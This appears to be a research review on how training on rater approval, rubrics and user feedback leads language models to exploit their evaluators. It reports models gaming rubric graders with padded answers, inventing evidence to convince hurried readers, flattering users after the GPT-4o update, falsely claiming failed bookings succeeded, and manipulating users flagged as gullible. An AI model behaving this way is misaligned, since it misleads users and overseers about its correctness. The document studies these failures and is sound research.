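Warmth should work better on people who asked the question than on people who only read the exchange. Sharma and colleagues included empathy, friendliness and optimism among the features they studied, but even with Anthropic's raters, who asked the questions themselves, none of these could have had an effect larger than six points, the maximum for any feature.

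### Personalisation

Personalisation barely helped models persuade the public, and a model usually has no information about a rater who didn't write the prompt. It can still tailor its answer to the user who did, and the rater may approve because the answer seems to suit that user.

Users reveal their views, mood and writing style as they chat, and chatbots readily use this information. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, all 14 became more likely to agree when they shouldn't have. The increase averaged seven percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

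This experiment measured the models' behaviour, and nobody rated the answers. It shows that models already produce tailored agreement, which training on askers' ratings could reinforce. It doesn't show that askers prefer a tailored answer to one that only agrees with what they just said. If they don't, most of the benefit of personalisation with raters comes from agreement.

### Threats, bribes and pleading

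Threats and bribes should fail on both askers and onlookers because, as Wentworth said, both groups know the model cannot carry them out.

Pleading works through sympathy, so it doesn't depend on the model having any power. A chatbot might beg for a good rating so that its developer won't retrain it. But in a typical comparison, both answers come from the same model or from two versions of it. Rejecting the answer with the plea does the model no more harm than rejecting the other, so sympathy gives the rater no reason to favour either. The plea is also off topic, which raters are good at noticing. Hosking's workers gave planted answers from a different prompt a lower rating more than 97% of the time.

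This is mostly reasoning from the rater's situation. Sharma's 23 features didn't include threats, bribes or pleas, which are presumably too rare in ordinary rating data to measure. The sceptic has a strong case here, but it is a small part of the argument, because a model whose threats don't raise its ratings can stop making them and sound confident instead.

### Do raters have opinions to change?

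It makes less sense to talk about "persuading" raters if many of them have no settled view to change, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political questions at different times. They divide ratings into four types: genuine preferences, preferences the rater made up on the spot, answers that reflect no preference, and answers produced by the wording or the interface.

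These types differ in how a model could exploit them. If a rater has no preference and chooses at random, no tactic will help, and the rating adds noise. If the rater makes up a preference on the spot, whatever stands out at that moment can decide it. People respond differently to a "90% survival rate" than to the equivalent "10% mortality rate". Similarly, a confident opening or a neat list of references could win a comparison.

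Onlookers have no pride at stake, which protects them against flattery, but they are also less likely than askers to have a settled view of what a good answer would be. Someone who wants to fix their own bicycle knows which part is broken and roughly what they need to be told. A contractor comparing two answers about that bicycle may have nothing to go on except which one reads better. The lack of a personal stake could therefore make onlookers more sensitive to tone and length.

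Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that an unstable preference can contain useful information. A rater who would choose the same answer in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for it, and a developer can reasonably train on that. Training on a choice becomes a problem when it depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording or which answer came first.

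Developers can test for this by showing raters the same pair again later, in the opposite order or with different wording. They could test persuasion tactics the same way, by making one answer sound more confident and counting how many raters switch their choice. The reward model will learn from the new choice even if the rater hasn't changed their mind.

### The tactics compared

The table shows whether each tactic works on hired raters and how strong the evidence is. "In part" means the tactic works only on some raters or only in some conditions.

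| Tactic | Does it carry over to hired raters? | Askers and onlookers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Yes | Works on both | Good: Hosking and colleagues varied the tone directly, and Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference in Anthropic's ratings |
| Length | Yes | Works on both | Strong that raters tend to choose longer answers; weak on how often this is a mistake |
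| Formatting | Probably | Probably works on both | Weak: plausible, but little direct measurement |
| Citations | Yes, when raters can't easily check them | Works on both | Moderate: crowdworkers' choices and a small experiment with physicians |
| Many specific claims | Probably | Probably works on both | Moderate for the public; for raters, mostly an inference from time limits and the preference for length |
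| Agreement and flattery | In part | Works on askers, much less on onlookers | Good for agreement with askers; limited for onlookers and for outright praise |
| Warmth and positive emotion | In part | Probably stronger for askers | Weak to moderate, and some of the preference is legitimate |
| Personalisation | In part | Needs an asker, or an onlooker judging on the user's behalf | Weak: small effect on the public and no direct test on raters |
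| Stories and moral appeals | Probably not | No clear difference | Weak for raters, but they add little even with the public |
| Pleading | Probably not | Fails on both | Weak: reasoning from the rater's situation |
| Threats and bribes | No | Fails on both | Strong reasoning, but no rating data |

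## Do rubrics and AI graders remove the weaknesses of human raters?

An AI grader doesn't get tired or lose pay by checking a claim, and a rubric tells it what to look for, so using one should prevent some of the mistakes human raters make. But in several experiments in 2026, models trained on rubric scores learned to score higher with answers that other judges considered worse. More accurate graders reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. One likely reason is that most rubrics reward answers for what they include and do little to penalise false or useless additions.

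### How a checklist becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes an early version of the method. For each question in medicine or science, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, with labels such as "Essential", "Optional" and "Pitfall". Developers can then ask an AI grader for one overall score, or have it judge each criterion separately and add up the results. The second approach is more common:

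$$R = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. The value $s_k$ is 1 if the grader decides the answer meets the criterion, and 0 if not. When the criterion describes a fault, $s_k$ is 1 if the answer avoids it. The reward $R$ runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user has twisted an ankle and asks what to do. The model replies: "Rest it, put ice on it and keep it raised. Sprains always heal within three days." The grader applies this rubric:

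| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to see a doctor if the ankle can't bear weight | 5 | No |
| Recommends rest | 2 | Yes |
| Recommends ice | 2 | Yes |
| Recommends raising the ankle | 1 | Yes |
| Avoids telling the user to keep running | 2 | Yes |

The answer earns 7 of the 12 points, for a reward of 0.58. Its second sentence is false, because a bad sprain can take weeks to heal, but no criterion covers that error. If the model adds the advice about seeing a doctor, the reward rises to 1, even with the false sentence still there.

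Companies seem to use rubrics to train current models, although they publish few details. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A rubric reward can go wrong because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems at Scale AI. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on medical and science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

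A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% of criteria in each subject.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They then calculated the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected.

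| Subject | Weak grader, early in training | Weak grader, late in training | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the apparent new successes were answers that the panel unanimously judged to be failures. The rise was similar when the researchers trained versions of the model two and four times as large, so it wasn't limited to a very small model.

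Like hurried examiners, both the weak and the strong grader gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point that it should have stated, or discussed something related instead. The proportions of these mistakes were nearly the same for both graders, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

The panel can be wrong too, but its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human experts agree with one another on similar tasks. HealthBench, a separate benchmark that tests medical answers against rubrics written by doctors, also supports the result. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak grader's own scores stayed high. The model trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

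### When the rubric is incomplete

A strong grader could still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

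| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers still told the judges without the rubric to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it probably made the preference for the original model stronger than neutral instructions would have.

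To find out why the two verdicts differed, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. By its classification, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria that reward it for being correct or avoiding some other fault. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the main facts a good answer should mention but not every falsehood it might contain.

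Training pushed the model in the direction the weights favoured. The share of inclusion criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for correctness and avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more claims, including more false ones.

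Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they trained only one model in each condition. When they compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more claims and more errors. But meeting those criteria had almost no correlation with the *share* of claims that were false, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims.

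The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions. Where both sets of judges had a preference, the judges without a rubric chose the original model 57% of the time. The researchers connect the weaker effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoiding faults. But the rubrics can't explain the preferences of judges who never saw them, because the model hadn't trained on HealthBench. A simpler explanation is that the model's answers to these questions grew less, to 3,444 characters.

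### The trouble with adding up points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another possible cause by keeping the criteria the same and changing how they combine into a reward. It first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum as the reward. The model's HealthBench rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of doctors' criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care.

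When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury a referral in verbose text.

In a weighted sum, points for minor advice can make up for missing the most important advice. To measure this incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase produced. Naming another relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. A model that can't reliably make the right medical decision can therefore score well by mentioning more things, which it already learned to do in pretraining.

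The researchers then trained the model again with different rewards:

| Training reward | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if every criterion is met | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall judgment | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its points | 36.8 |

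Grouping helps because an answer that misses an essential criterion also loses the easy points grouped with it. If the ankle rubric grouped the advice about seeing a doctor with rest and ice, the answer would earn none of those nine points, and its reward would fall from 0.58 to 0.25.

Shorter answers did almost no better, so length seems to be more a symptom than the cause. Grouping recovered only about a third of the loss. This is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, since points still add up across groups and the rubrics still reward additions more than they penalise errors. The untrained model's lead also needs qualifying, because its cautious answers did well on the doctors' criteria but missed most of what the detailed rubrics asked for.

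The damage depended on the subject. Under the weighted sum, scores on comparable criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but the model may have worked the extra material into the text instead of appending it.

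### Claim density without persuasion

These results closely resemble those of the political experiments, in which packing messages with facts made chatbots more persuasive but less accurate. The mechanism is different, though, because hearing many facts about a policy may persuade a voter to support it, while a grader simply awards points for the checklist items it finds.

The errors also differ a little, because a higher rubric score mostly came with more claims rather than a larger share of false ones.

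Premise 3 of the mismatch argument says that tactics that work on the public fail on raters. If a tactic is something the model does, such as adding claims, the premise is false here, because adding claims works on both the public and raters. A sceptic could define a tactic more narrowly, as a way of changing someone's mind. Premise 3 could then still be true, but it would no longer protect the developer, because training rewards approval rather than persuasion.

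This partly supports the sceptic. A model could learn to fill its answers with checklist items without understanding how people are persuaded, so these experiments are poor evidence that such knowledge helps a model exploit its raters.

However, the finished model talks to the public. If rubric training makes the model include more facts in every answer, the training may also make it more persuasive, even though no one trained it to persuade. Developers could check this by running the political experiments on a model before and after rubric training.

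### Graders have biases of their own

AI graders also respond to style and rhetoric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI graders favoured long, flattering or self-praising answers. Replacing crowdworkers with AI graders may not change whose tastes the model learns, since some AI graders agree with crowdworkers more often than with experts.

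It is hard to study one bias in an ordinary grader, which may have several at once. Wang and colleagues therefore planted a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on the score

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J + 0.5\,b$$

where $J$ is an AI grader's ordinary score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen stylistic feature and 0 if it doesn't. The model's reward included the bonus, but the researchers could also track $J$ on its own to see whether the answers were improving.

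They tried four features on each of two tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. This began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. It tended to begin sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training, perhaps because training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers.

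The researchers suspect that in the other two runs the model used the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. That fits the idea that how often a model shows a behaviour unprompted matters more than whether it could produce it on request.

The planted biases harmed performance. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A fixed bonus is probably easier to learn than a natural bias, which may appear only some of the time, so these runs are weak evidence of how biased ordinary graders are.

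AI writes many of the rubrics as well. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics from 11 models on questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. An unsupported answer scored at least as high as an honest one in 8–26% of cases, though the rates depended heavily on how the researchers checked the answers. Hiring experts to write the rubrics doesn't automatically solve this. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes a method for expert-written rubrics, warns that a naive rubric can give partial credit to confidently wrong answers.

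### Which remedies work?

One simple remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single shortcut would be rewarded every time. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stricter judge, and tested the models on benchmarks not used in training.

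With the full rubric, the stricter judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. The table gives the stricter judge's average scores late in training:

| Subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

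Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Peak scores were about the same either way. The benefit was less consistent in smaller models.

Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping each one independently. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time, compared with 50% if they are dropped as a pair. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the model was already learning to exploit those criteria.

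A developer could also stop training at the peak, but the training grader's scores don't show when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being given it. In every run, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

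Another option is to charge for length. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark, adjusts each score for the length of the answer. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the length in characters, and $c$ is 0.0000294. Every extra 1,000 characters subtracts about 2.9 points out of 100.

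The penalty is enough only if it exceeds the points the extra text earns. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew by about 3,700 characters and met another 13.5% of the rubric by weight. HealthBench Professional's rate would have deducted only 10.9 points for that growth, so the longer answers would still have scored higher. The KMed report uses a steeper rate for another benchmark, HealthBench Hard, which would have deducted 29 points. A penalty that steep could also discourage useful detail.

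Developers also adapt to a length penalty once they know about it. *MDIA* (2026) reports that the developers of an AI system for clinical questions added a length target to its instructions and cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. This improved the system's score, but it doesn't prove that its medical decisions got better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shortening answers had barely improved medical decisions. Length doesn't fully explain rubric scores, though. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), adjusting for length left the ranking of ten models unchanged on real cases and nearly unchanged on standardised ones.

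Another approach is to improve the rubric itself. A rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use AI agents to look for such gaps and repair them before training starts. In 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other AI-written rubrics, models trained on the repaired rubrics did best. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes revising rubrics during training, so that penalties catch subtler versions of a fault once the model has learned to avoid the obvious ones.

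Developers can also give the grader tools to check facts, as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) proposes. Its instructions tell the grader not to reward length, confident wording or polish for their own sake, and not to assume that a plausible claim is true. If the central claim is wrong, a criterion about correctness should normally score below 40 out of 100. But the grader is also told to judge only the listed criteria, so it would still ignore the false sentence about sprains unless someone had added a criterion for accuracy.

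## What happened when models were trained on hired raters' judgments and on users' ratings?

Training on users' ratings has made a major chatbot flatter its users, and its developer has explained how. The evidence about hired raters is weaker. In the best-known experiment, feedback training made wrong answers much more convincing to paid evaluators. But a later re-examination found serious faults in the training set-up, and when the critics repaired one part, the model became more accurate instead. The two cases also differ in so many ways that the raters alone can't explain the contrast.

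### Three minutes per answer

Wen and colleagues tested whether feedback training makes a model better at convincing people that it is right without making it more accurate. They used two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, the model got a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). It picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

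Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. After teaching them to imitate good examples, the researchers used reinforcement learning with three different rewards, one per run:

- In one reading run, the reward model had learned from recruited judges in an earlier experiment, who had assessed answers and arguments with no time limit.
- In the other reading run, the reward model had learned from 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.
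- In the programming run, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers used easy tests to imitate them. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

Only one of the three runs therefore used recruited judges' verdicts, and none used raters working under a developer's guidelines.

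To test the results, the researchers hired 35 readers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dropped people who did badly in practice rounds, such as readers who agreed blindly with the model and programmers who seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts.

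Readers had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict or $1.50 for a wrong one. They could consult the passage, but its 5,000 tokens would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they could only search for the relevant parts. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

The table shows how their verdicts changed. The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

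| Training reward | Change in share of answers approved (points) | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: recruited judges | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena visitors | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the training runs. After models were trained on the hired raters' judgments, readers were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random.

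Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. People also tried at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence fitted the answer. One reader accepted a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", although the model had made up the statistics.

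The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the small named functions that make a program easy to follow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code ran tests instead, and the programs often passed them. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

### The missing passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) describe trying to build on this experiment. Their copy of the reading model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers, whatever the question.

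The code suggested why, since it cut each passage the model saw during training to its first 482 tokens, or about a tenth of its length. When the critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

The reward models scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without the passage, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. The model writing the arguments usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, so training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

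Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%. The reward also rose, this time because the answers were better.

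This large reversal was found only in the run with the Chatbot Arena reward. The critics didn't retrain the other two models, partly because each run took eight expensive processors about three days. They also didn't show any answers to human evaluators, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. That could happen even as the model became more accurate.

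It is also unclear which of the critics' fixes mattered. In a further run, they removed the passages again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it didn't fall. Since they defined reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, they concluded that it had already disappeared. The newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop accuracy from falling, so the missing passages can't fully explain the original result, although the critics attribute the reward hacking entirely to them in their summary.

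One possible explanation is a change in the prompts. The new prompts described a check that flagged any quotation that didn't match the passage word for word, and told the reward model not to trust flagged quotations. Inventing evidence was one of the original model's main tactics, so this check alone could have made a large difference.

The critics' definition of reward hacking is also narrow. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance is still receiving undeserved reward. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while correctness barely changed.

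The critics also found in the programming code that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the model could write at most 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense programs. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming.

### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that they had used flawed rewards deliberately to imitate weak supervision, in which a person with little time can't check every answer against a long article. They added that common training software cuts text short and that many companies can't afford to train on long passages. They still consider the behaviour unintended because they hadn't prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. The lead author also pointed out that the judges in the earlier experiment hadn't seen the full passage either.

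Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, including debates between models and a tool that verified quotations. They also note that the original paper never mentions that the reward models did not have access to the passage.

The reply is only partly convincing. Real raters work with too little time, and some of Google's contractors had to judge answers on subjects they didn't know. But even a hurried rater can check something, which these reward models couldn't do. The reply is even weaker on why the model itself wasn't given the passage. Limited computing power may explain it, but a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the text it needs.

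The experiment shows that if a reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training on it can make wrong answers more convincing to screened, paid people who have some means of checking. It doesn't show that standard feedback training makes models misleading by default. The faults in the code affect the explanation for why the models changed, but the evaluators' mistakes were real.

The two reading runs also come unusually close to a comparison of rater pools. They used the same task and the same kind of starting model, and their evaluators came from the same group of readers, but the rewards came from recruited judges in the first run and website visitors in the second. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first run and 23.5 in the second.

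This counts against premise 3, that what works on the public fails on raters. The model learned to write arguments that worked on hired readers, and it learned this about as well from a reward based on ordinary website visitors' votes as from one based on recruited judges' judgments.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the recruited judges had assessed single answers to reading questions, while the visitors had compared pairs of answers to their own questions. The visitors' data also contained more than four times as many comparisons as the judges' data contained questions. More importantly, neither reward model was given the passage. If the recruited judges' main advantage was that they checked the evidence in the passage, a reward model without the passage would have lost that advantage.

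### Why the critics set user feedback apart

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in real products, but through users' feedback, which they consider importantly different from annotators' feedback. They think the experiment reveals little about how much misleading behaviour ordinary training on annotators' judgments produces.

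Williams and colleagues draw the same distinction because annotators are usually anonymous to the model. Micah Carroll, one of the critics, was also a lead author of their study, so the two papers are not independent support for the distinction.

A developer can also give a hired rater the source passage, a longer deadline or a second opinion, and can replace a rater who keeps missing errors. Users, by contrast, choose when to leave feedback and don't have to give a reason.

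### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest real-world case is ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains each version with several reward signals that measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal helps determine how the model behaves.

OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It also changed how the model used feedback and memory, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

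Before the launch, results from OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their results with those for the old version. The users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, worried about its tone and style. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

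OpenAI sided with the users and began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finishing the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. The model flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. Its measures included thumbs ratings and users' choices between two answers, so it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattering people would also do well on the test. Users can also later regret what pleased them at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's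 interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The expert testers' reaction gives the sceptic some support, because they knew how the model was supposed to behave and were less impressed than ordinary users. But they were experienced model designers with time to explore, not contractors working under a time limit, and even they didn't identify the fault. They might not have rated the flattering answers lower in a side-by-side comparison.

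OpenAI didn't say whether the primary signal came from hired raters, AI graders, automatic checks or a mixture, so the case doesn't show that users corrupted a model that hired raters had kept honest. The company also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. The problem isn't limited to users' ratings, since Anthropic's paid workers also tended to reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the growth of sycophancy in training to biases in preference data generally.

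### Hearts and goodbyes

An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user feedback much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same weights for two reward models based on expert annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The versions differed in the weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3) given to a third reward model, which predicted whether a user would respond to a message with a heart.

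Users of Meta's chatbot leave hearts on only about one message in 1,000. To get enough examples, the researchers collected a million conversations and ensured that a tenth of them included a heart. They then tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on users' hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
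| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so it estimates how helpful those annotators would find an answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.25-point gap between the first and last rows means they would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56% of the time. The gain in hearts was also small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

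Putting more weight on hearts made the model's answers more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in emotional conversations, such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. The answers didn't get noticeably longer, because the researchers had checked that the reward model didn't strongly favour length. Han and colleagues also found that this reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so training on it alone would have done little to encourage accuracy.

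The clearest case of reward hacking involved goodbyes. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned the association, and the most heavily trained version of the chat model began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

This probably had little to do with persuasion. People say goodbye after conversations they already liked, so the goodbye isn't why they liked them. A hired rater comparing two replies to the same message would be less likely to confuse cause and effect in this way, because both replies come at the same point in the conversation and only one ends it too soon. So some of the difference between user feedback and hired ratings may come from how a company collects feedback, and would remain even if the same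 people gave both.

Han and colleagues tested part of this by keeping only one answer from each pair in Anthropic's old comparisons and labelling it as a winner or a loser. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on full pairs. But each label still came from someone comparing two answers, whereas a heart shows only that one user chose to react to one message.

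The experiment holds more constant than the GPT-4o case does, but it still doesn't compare training on users with training on annotators, because every version learned from annotators. Some of the fall in helpfulness might also have happened with any third goal, since training a model to win hearts leaves less training for helpfulness. The helpfulness score comes from annotators' judgments, so it can't be used to tell whether the baseline had learned to exploit the annotators. For example, if invented citations easily fooled annotators, a model that invented citations would score well.

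### The easily influenced two per cent

Training on user feedback can also cause damage that a developer misses by looking only at averages. Williams and colleagues showed this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They used other language models to simulate users, and repeatedly trained the chatbot on its best- and worst-rated conversations.

The researchers first assumed that every user could be won over by harmful means. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was supporting drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Users couldn't see the booking system's error messages, so they gave these false claims good ratings.

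Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take heroin, so the researchers ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot also saw a short history of each user, which described some as gullible and others as independent. It learned to behave well with nearly everyone but to give harmful encouragement to the gullible users.

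One pair of conversations began with the same message, from a chef who kept losing his temper with his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. When the history described the chef as independent, the chatbot praised him for facing the problem and offered to help him find its causes. When it described him as gullible, the chatbot blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

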